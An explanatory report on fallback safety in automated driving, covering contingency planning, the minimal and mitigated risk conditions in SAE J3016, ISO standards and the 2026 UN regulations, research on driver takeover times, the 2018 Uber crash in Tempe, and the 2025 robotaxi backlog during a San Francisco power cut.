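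CVaR depends on how large a share of the worst outcomes the designer includes. Over all outcomes it is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames use such risk measures to define safety. With CVaR, a system counts as safe if the average of its worst safety margins is at least zero, so some individual outcomes can still be failures.

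### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these figures depend on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the van is parked outside a school and the true figure is 1 in 50, the car exceeds its 1% limit and the calculation doesn't show it. Estimates for hidden road users are especially uncertain because the car has no measurements of them. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes that a hidden vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere along the hidden stretch of lane and travels at no more than 10 m/s. It uses the resulting risk score to limit the car's speed.

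A scenario tree can reduce this dependence on probability estimates. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, the probabilities may affect each branch's weight in the total cost, but every branch has to be safe whatever its weight. If the planner underestimates the chance of a pedestrian, it may choose a less comfortable emergency stop, but it must still be able to stop.

This protection disappears if the planner uses probabilities to decide which branches to include, or if it treats a likely outcome as certain. Zheng and colleagues mention 95% as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver's intention as settled, and an overconfident predictor would reach it too soon. One remedy is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set margins that should cover the true outcome with a chosen frequency. It works only if conditions on the road resemble those in which engineers collected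 the errors.

### Futures missing from the tree

The safety requirements apply only to futures in the tree. Even the speed of 10 m/s depends on the assumption that the pedestrian comes into view at 15 metres. If someone could step out only 5 metres ahead, the same formula would give a top speed of 5 m/s. The designer has to decide which possibilities to leave out.

Nyberg and colleagues respond by planning against a set of possible movements by hidden vehicles instead of a list of examples. Their planner stores a verified fallback at every step, as in runtime assurance, and checks that full braking would avoid every place a hidden vehicle could reach. This covers futures that nobody thought to list, as long as the calculated set contains every movement that can occur. They also assume that the car correctly detects everything within its line of sight, and they limit the set to movements that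 traffic rules allow.

Other planners leave out futures to save time. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that keeping only the most likely predictions can remove a dangerous one. Their method instead combines predictions that leave the car similar room to drive, and confines the car to the space that is free under all of them, so the plan is safe under each. In their tests, however, they allowed only two or three branches and kept the most probable ones if more remained. A dangerous but unlikely future could still be dropped then, or the neural network might never have predicted it.

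### Sixteen futures from four cars

The number of possible futures grows quickly with traffic. If each nearby car may do one of two things, four cars give 2⁴ = 16 combinations and twenty give about a million. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) reports a simulated motorway overtaking manoeuvre with four such cars. A planner whose branches could separate at several times completed it safely, while one with a single branching time did not finish. But the median time to compute each plan was 2.14 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 64 metres. In other simulated encounters, the additional branching times did not always help.

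Planners can keep the tree small in several ways. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) lets branches split only during the first few steps, then follows each one to the end. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) describes a planner that assumes the other driver's decision is fully known once the branches separate. This keeps the problem simple, but a real driver may still hesitate after that point. Bouzidi and colleagues combined similar predictions, which cut computing time from 233 to 64 milliseconds, short enough to update the plan ten times a second. Adding a third branch brought almost no further benefit.

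Zheng and colleagues conclude that faster solvers allow larger trees but can't remove the underlying growth. Ending each branch in a controlled invariant set also helps, because the tree then doesn't have to extend indefinitely to show that the car stays safe. It can cover the few seconds in which the car is expected to receive more information, and leave the time after that to a simple policy such as staying stopped.

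## Minimal risk conditions in driving standards and law

A car that plans for every contingency to end in a stop also needs a suitable place to stop. Standards bodies and regulators have to write rules for many kinds of vehicle and road, and they have mostly avoided prescribing a single manoeuvre. They ask for a low-risk end state and evidence that the vehicle will reach it, and let the manoeuvre and stopping place depend on the circumstances.

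The case for not prescribing a single manoeuvre in law is that each one is wrong in some situations. An immediate halt suits a shuttle at walking pace, but in the fast lane of a motorway it puts a stationary obstacle in front of traffic at 130 km/h. A car can't pull onto the hard shoulder on a bridge that has none. In a tunnel filling with smoke, the best response is probably to keep driving until the car is outside. A law that required any one of these responses would force some vehicles to do it even when a safer option was available.

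A fixed manoeuvre is also a poor test of safety. A car can stop flawlessly in its lane just beyond a blind crest, where following drivers may not see it in time. If the law requires only a stop in lane, a manufacturer gains no legal advantage by fitting the extra sensors that would let the car reach a lay-by. The manufacturer also knows its system's weaknesses far better than a regulator does, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

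A rule about outcomes needs a criterion that doesn't depend on what a particular vehicle can do, and the most widely used definition of a minimal risk condition does not easily provide one.

### Who has to reach the stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stopped condition to which either a person or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash.

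Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ largely in who must be able to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system relies on a fallback user and keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking that person to intervene. The person then resumes driving or, if it seems necessary, brings the car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system must be able to reach that condition by itself. It may offer to let someone on board drive, but its designers may also block takeovers if doing so lowers the risk of a crash.

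Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder. J3016 still classes them as Level 3 because they can't guarantee reaching a minimal risk condition in every case within their ODD. The levels describe the role that designers intend for the system, regardless of how it performs on a particular trip.

Under J3016, how a Level 4 or 5 vehicle stops depends on the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. The vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or drive back to a depot. During the fallback it may limit its speed and may temporarily leave its ODD. A car designed only for motorways, for example, might have to use an ordinary road to reach a car park.

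J3016 also defines a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS. It brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path if a Level 3 user fails to respond for a prolonged period, or if a catastrophic event disables the ADS. A car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on could therefore be in a minimal risk condition or have been stopped by a failure mitigation strategy, depending on whether the ADS or another part of the vehicle commanded the brakes.

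### A definition that any system can meet

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, argued in a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. A Level 4 system is one that reliably achieves a minimal risk condition. If that condition is whatever state the system can achieve in its circumstances, the system always achieves it, and even a car whose ADS can only stop in its own lane counts as Level 4. But a car that stops in lane when its driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of Level 3, so Level 3 would no longer exist as a separate category.

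Classifying the Level 3 car's stop as a failure mitigation strategy, and therefore not a minimal risk condition, does little to defend J3016. J3016 acknowledges that an ADS may share processors and code with the rest of the vehicle, so a manufacturer could move the stopping function from one to the other without changing how the car behaves.

J3016 also uses "minimal risk condition" in two ways. Its notes on fallback give a missing shoulder as a reason a Level 3 system might be unable to reach one, which implies that stopping in lane doesn't qualify, but its notes on the condition itself allow a Level 4 system to stop in its current path.

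Smith proposes to replace the single term "minimal risk condition" with two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state that the vehicle can reach given the limits of its automated driving system (ADS), the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Three cases involving a Level 4 system show how they differ.

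In the first case, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car can't reach the shoulder. The best any ADS could do is stop in lane, switch on the hazard lights and call for help, so this is both the attainable and the expected condition. In the second, a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle, with or without a driver. The attainable and expected conditions are again the same, because the obstacle is in the surroundings.

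In the third, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in lane may be the best it can do. But the car can still roll and steer, and the shoulder is open, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. By Smith's standard, the ADS has failed. He adds that this isn't necessarily a reason to condemn the system, since engineers plan for imperfect parts, and that the ADS should still reduce the risk as far as it can.

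The two terms can be compared using two sets of end states. E contains those the vehicle could reach safely with a fully capable ADS, and A contains those it can reach safely with the ADS it has. Every state in A is also in E, so the best state in E is at least as good as the best in A. After the deer strike, the shoulder is in E but no longer in A. Under J3016's wording, the standard depends on A, so a poorly designed ADS shrinks A and has a lower standard to meet. Under Smith's wording, the standard depends on E, which stays the same however the ADS is designed. For instance, if an ADS without adequate reserve power loses its main supply, the car can reach fewer states safely, but Smith's standard still depends on those it could have reached with a fully capable ADS.

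Smith derives from this a minimum requirement for every level, which is that the vehicle should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the surroundings or the vehicle itself, apart from its ADS, prevents this. The human driver is expected to achieve this at Level 3, and the ADS at Level 4.

Smith concedes that the boundary between an ADS and the rest of a vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself. He answers that J3016 already draws this boundary when it defines a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle rather than of the ADS.

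The word "prevent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean "make impossible" or "make too risky". A car may be physically able to cross three lanes of dense traffic to reach the shoulder, but crossing may be more dangerous than stopping where it is. If "prevent" includes "make too risky", somebody has to compare the risks, and the minimum requirement is no longer a simple test. The requirement still improves on J3016, because the comparison assumes a working ADS, so a manufacturer can't weaken the requirement by building a worse one.

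### Ranking the places to stop

Smith had also proposed a hierarchy of end states that might qualify as minimal risk, depending on the circumstances. The vehicle could stop in place, in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park or, at the top of the hierarchy, at the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) likewise matched the vehicle's behaviour to its condition and environment. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* supports such hierarchies because a system can degrade in many ways, and a car that has lost one camera has more options than one that has lost its steering.

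Ranking the places where a vehicle could stop leaves out the danger of reaching them. The guide BSI Flex 1888 therefore assesses the manoeuvre and the end condition together. It calls the combination a minimal risk event, and the aim is to find the one with the lowest overall risk.

Some invented figures show why the combination matters. Suppose a car in the middle lane of a motorway has to stop. These are the chances of an injury per 100,000 such stops:

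| Choice | During the manoeuvre | While standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Cross to the shoulder | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Cross to the shoulder without side sensors | 40 | 3 | 43 |

The car should cross to the shoulder if all its sensors work, and stop in its lane if its side sensors have failed. In Smith's terms, stopping in the lane is the attainable condition after the failure, with a risk of 21, and reaching the shoulder with all sensors working is the expected condition, with a risk of 9. The sensor failure therefore adds 12 to the risk, more than doubling it.

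The order can also change when the sensors are working properly. In a traffic jam, the risk of standing in lane might fall from 20 to 2, which would make stopping in lane the safest choice, with a total of 3. Under a fixed hierarchy, the car would still go to the shoulder. But the calculation depends on accurate risk estimates, and a manufacturer that underestimates the danger of standing in a live lane could use it to justify routinely stopping there.

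ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sets engineering requirements for minimal risk manoeuvres by light-duty vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It divides these manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. The vehicle should stop in the safest achievable way, which isn't necessarily the quickest, and it may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for example by stopping in lane. The choice of manoeuvre depends on the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and the standard allows the vehicle to change from one type to another during the manoeuvre.

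Part 1 sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). The difference matters on a bend. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 metres per second in a straight line travels 112.5 metres. If the road curves with a radius of one kilometre, the lane curves more than 6 metres away from the car's path over that distance. An in-lane stop therefore requires working steering and some knowledge of where the lane is.

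Neither type takes the car to the shoulder, so a car could meet the requirements for an in-lane stop and still fall short of Smith's expected condition on any road with a usable shoulder. The standard describes how to carry out each manoeuvre well, but doesn't establish that the simplest one is enough.

ISO treats these manoeuvres as a last resort. Once a manoeuvre has started, the ADS cannot return to normal operation automatically, so a false alarm interrupts the trip at least until someone intervenes. The standard does not specify how to detect failures or when to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the many possible triggers.

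### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two share much of their content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and GTR 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also suits countries such as the United States that certify vehicles in other ways. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

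Both texts follow the outcome-based approach. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft that went forward in January required an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. They must also monitor vehicles in service. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

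The regulations use "mitigated risk condition" where J3016 has "minimal risk condition". Parts of the drafts still referred to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" until May, when a drafting proposal replaced this with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a change that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records without giving a reason. In 2020 a UN group had preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions, as GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) notes. In ordinary usage, "mitigated" is weaker than either term, because a mitigated risk need only be lower than it would otherwise have been, not the lowest available.

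The regulations distinguish two kinds of driving feature. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explanation by a vehicle-security company, describes ADSF-1 as needing a fallback user and ADSF-2 as designed to work without one. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if no user is available or the user doesn't respond. This is stricter than J3016 at Level 3, which doesn't require the system to be able to reach such a condition in every case.

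A UK paper for the drafting group's October session, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the events that may lead to a mitigated risk condition: collisions, faults, a remote command to shut the feature down, leaving the ODD, and a failed handover to a fallback user. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council consider the wording inadequate for emergencies that leave too little time for a handover. They have asked for an explicit condition that an ADSF-1 feature must go straight to the fallback in such emergencies, rather than hand control to someone unprepared.

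According to guidance proposed for the group's July session, the regulations specify when a mitigated risk condition is required, but not the process or the end state. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises it, the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

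Braking limits are less prominent in the GTR than in UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final round of drafting on the GTR removed the square brackets, which mark unsettled text, from a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². The threshold appears in an annex table that also refers to the fallback. It matches the braking rate that Regulation 157 sets for a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it isn't necessarily a limit on how hard the car may brake.

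Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will then count as adopted and enter into force, at the earliest at the end of January 2027. GTR 26 is not directly binding. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement starts its own national process to adopt all or part of a GTR, and gives written notice of the reason if it finds that it can't. China told the drafting group's parent body in January that it was basing a national regulation on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

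### A completed stop in the wrong place

The regulations require manufacturers to report certain events, including an ADS's failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out that the draft didn't require a report when a vehicle achieved the condition but stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. It also noted that the draft didn't define an unsafe stop location.

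Suppose a driverless car loses a sensor and stops in its lane just past a blind bend. Several drivers swerve around it, and nobody is hurt. Because the car is stationary with its parking brake on, it has reached the minimal risk condition, and the near misses need not be reported as a failure to reach it. Regulators would then lack the information they need to judge, before a stopped car causes a crash or blocks an ambulance, whether manufacturers are choosing sensible places to stop.

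Nothing in the drafting record shows that the final text closed this gap. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the June amendments mentions changes to the fallback requirements and data recording, but none to the reporting of unsafe stops. When the experts revised the accompanying guidance in July, they removed its provisions on the stop location. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they agreed to return in the next phase to cases where the chosen location may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on.

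The July revision also added an example of failing to achieve the condition, in which the ADS does not enter a safe state as the manufacturer's safety case describes. Smith's objection applies here in a different form, because a manufacturer whose safety case describes only stops in lane will meet its own description every time the car stops in its lane, even when the shoulder beside it is open.

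The regulations do contain an independent standard, the competent and careful human driver. If the car could still roll and steer, such a driver would normally pull onto the shoulder, which is close to Smith's expected condition. An approval authority could use this comparison to reject a safety case that covers only stops in the current lane. SAE made a similar suggestion in another April proposal that, after leaving the ODD, both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

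How well this works depends on the authorities, because under draft guidance manufacturers explain how they determined and applied the human standard, and an authority decides whether the explanation is good enough. Two authorities could therefore accept different stops for the same car on the same road. The UN has set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, to encourage uniform practice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has also identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provisions for assessing them.

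### Left to the second phase

Mitigated risk conditions are on the work list for a second phase of drafting, which is due to begin with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. In its October paper, the UK asks how to define these conditions, how to assess their risks, whether the feature should switch off afterwards, and what duties continue once the vehicle has stopped. Canada wants to require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it, so the requirement would also cover the system's choice of stopping place.

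The experts also postponed explaining how features with and without a fallback user should differ in reaching the condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they preferred to omit the explanation in April because they had not fully explored the differences. Remote support is also unresolved, and the UK has suggested considering requirements for what an ADS should do when it expects help from a remote operator and none arrives. The UK has also noted that the rules have no provisions for reactivating a feature after a fault has cleared, so they don't specify when a stopped car may drive on.

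According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the plan for the second phase, the experts will prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) indicates that the guidance document could be adopted sooner, in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect on schedule, authorities may therefore have to judge the first applications without agreed guidance, and they may have to work even longer without a definition of an unsafe place to stop.

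## Whether people can take over in time

The UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly people can return to driving after several minutes of reading or watching a film. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this question, nearly all in driving simulators.

### What counts as taking over

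In a typical experiment, software drives a simulated car while a volunteer reads or does another task. A sound, message or vibration then signals the volunteer to take over. The time budget is the time between this request and when the system can no longer cope, for example when the car would reach a stationary vehicle. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which used a simulator at Delft University of Technology, each volunteer took control nine times while doing a memory task. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, when the car was seven seconds from a collision. A volunteer who expects a request within a minute is probably better prepared than a driver who hasn't had one for an hour.

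Studies also differ in when they stop timing a takeover. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* measures the time until the driver presses a "takeover" button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses the time until the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take this to be turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. Neither measure shows that the driver understands the traffic or can drive well in it.

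Drivers need longer to drive well again than to take over. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the steering, eye movements and muscle activity of 15 people who had to steer around an obstacle. In the first second after the takeover request, the drivers hardly steered. From about two to six seconds they tended to steer too far, and only after that did their steering become stable. The researchers illustrate these stages with three of the drivers, so the boundaries are approximate. Still, a driver who is recorded as taking over in two seconds may only be starting the least steady part of the manoeuvre.

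### From two seconds to twenty-five

Eriksson and Stanton asked people to resume driving when there was no emergency in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the 26 participants were aged 20 to 52 and travelled at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a secondary task. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. They responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had a secondary task.

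Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The meta-analysis also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
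| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound, compared with visual only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

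Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, which helps to explain the very long times. The longest mean in the meta-analysis, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study, who took 25.7 seconds, might therefore have been faster in an emergency. But a driver who responds fast may still not be coping, because people under time pressure often brake or steer dangerously hard.

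More recent experiments therefore measure the quality of the takeover as well as its speed. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), for example, measures reaction time, takeover quality and drivers' understanding of the situation separately.

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, had volunteers read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary one eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 collided with something, usually the first of the faster cars. Most of those who collided had therefore taken control and moved into a lane that wasn't clear, rather than sitting still until they hit the stationary vehicle.

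The drivers who avoided a collision remembered the surrounding vehicles somewhat better. Most of them had stopped or slowed sharply and let both faster cars pass. The researchers chose a scenario in which 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier study, so the 44% collision rate does not estimate the rate on ordinary roads. But the 56% success rate is far below the 90% that ISO 26262 requires for any rating better than "difficult or impossible to control".

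Sleep makes taking over harder. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, had 24 tired volunteers nap for up to an hour in a simulated car, then gave them up to 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty road. Those who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors afterwards than those who were already awake. The volunteers were told to take over as soon as possible, so the experiment doesn't show whether waiting the full 30 seconds would have helped.

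### Why the average is the wrong figure

If a designer sets the deadline at the average takeover time, a large share of drivers will miss it. Takeover times also have a long upper tail, because nobody can respond much faster than the average but some people respond far more slowly. Neville Stanton told The Engineer that designers have to accommodate the full range of times, not just the mean or median.

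Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, the results for different deadlines would be:

| Deadline for the first input | Too late | Per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 42% | 4,200 |
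| 7 s | 8% | 830 |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 120 |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 6 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the driver still has to avoid the hazard after the first input. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed at least four more seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate. With a hazard ten seconds away, that leaves six seconds for the first input, and about 16% of the drivers in this example would be too late.

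The curve also leaves out people who never respond, whom experiments usually exclude from the mean. Zhang and colleagues warn that the danger may lie in extremely rare cases, such as a sleeping driver, and say their meta-analysis can't establish a safe time budget. On this evidence, ten seconds is enough for most alert drivers to respond, but not enough to ensure that nearly all of them can deal with a hazard that arrives when the ten seconds end. The UN rules are safer than that suggests because the car stops itself if the driver is late.

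### Tempe, March 2018

In the experiments, a signal normally tells the driver to act. The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was supposed to notice danger without one. The car, a modified Volvo with an experimental ADS, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last six seconds:

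| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification changes between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
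| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's previous locations. It therefore couldn't detect that the woman was walking across the road, and it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required harder braking, the system waited one second in case the alarm was false and relied on the operator to intervene, although these emergencies left the least time to do so. If braking at that limit still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system only slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact speed.

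The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, drivers with no other task took 2.46 seconds on average to take over, so even an attentive operator might have had little time to spare.

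About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alert, but in the crash the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The system would have had to detect the danger sooner to alert her earlier.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were off while the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also cut the crew from two operators to one five months before the crash. A camera filmed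 the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Inattention like hers is a predictable result of supervising automation. People detect failures less often when failures are rare, so the human backup can become less reliable as the system improves. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Engineers therefore can't calculate the risk by multiplying the system's failure rate by a fixed probability that the human fails.

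### Advising a car and driving it

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, but staff elsewhere can help it. With remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's question or suggests a route, while the ADS continues to steer, brake and watch for obstacles. With remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link. According to a December 2025 news report carried by LexisNexis, Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from the company's robotaxis, and operators around the world use remote control to varying degrees.

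Delay affects remote driving much more. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who appears from behind a van 15 metres ahead, a driver with a half-second reaction time could stop from up to 36 km/h. If sending the video and returning the command adds another half second, that limit falls to about 30 km/h. If the link fails completely, the vehicle is left without a driver.

A remote adviser can take longer to answer, provided the car is safe while it waits. The adviser can help a stopped car continue, for example by confirming that it may cross a junction with broken traffic lights. But an adviser can't respond in time to prevent a collision one second away, so remote assistance can't replace an onboard fallback in emergencies.

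The number of staff sets another limit. Suppose, in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks one question every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. About four people would be busy at any time, so a team of six could cope. If a citywide problem makes each car ask after every ten minutes of driving, the six people can answer only 12 questions a minute. The queue grows until about 880 cars are waiting, for an average of more than an hour each. Keeping up would take about 48 staff.

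### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

This kind of overload happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

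Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. The requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

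The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each request was reasonable for a single car in an uncertain situation, but the power cut caused many cars to send requests at once, and a team large enough for an ordinary day fell behind.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog but doesn't mention lost connections or give waiting times, so its account doesn't show how much the backlog and any lost connections each contributed. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

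Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent. If staff answer the cars' questions in the order they arrive, a car could get permission to move but have no room to do so.

### Which remedies the evidence supports

Driver monitoring can detect whether someone is in the seat, awake and looking at the road. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerted operators within seconds of their looking away, and put a second operator back in the car. The NTSB found that these changes began to address the problem. Monitoring could also be used to enforce the ban on handheld devices that Zhang and colleagues recommend wherever a takeover might be urgent. However, a camera can show that a driver is looking ahead even if the driver hasn't noticed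 a fast car approaching from behind. The evidence therefore supports using monitoring to find unavailable drivers, but not to establish that the others are ready.

Longer warnings help up to a point, but very long ones add little benefit, and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over, depending on the situation. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, though they say this needs more research. A system can give a long warning before a predictable event such as a motorway exit, but an obstacle that comes into view eight seconds ahead allows at most eight seconds' warning.

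An automatic stop has the strongest support because it still works if the driver does nothing. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, the car was about 244 metres from the obstacle when the request came. Braking at 4 m/s² would have taken 117 metres, so the car could have waited about four seconds for the driver and still stopped in its lane. A fixed ten-second wait would have been too long, because the car would have reached the obstacle after eight. The system therefore has to start braking based on the distance left. Stopping in the lane can itself be a hazard, since a vehicle behind might hit the car. With an automatic stop in place, a person is most useful for planned handovers and for deciding what to do after the stop.

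More remote staff would shorten an ordinary queue, but a company would have to keep enough people available for its worst day. Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and send staff fewer questions. In the invented fleet, the original six staff could cope if cars sent a question after every 100 minutes of driving instead of every ten. The risk is that a car will sometimes proceed when a person would have told it to wait, and Waymo's account describes no test of the change. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. That proof would have to cover a loss of mobile networks, when even a large remote team couldn't reach the cars.

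## Whether the system notices that it needs to fall back

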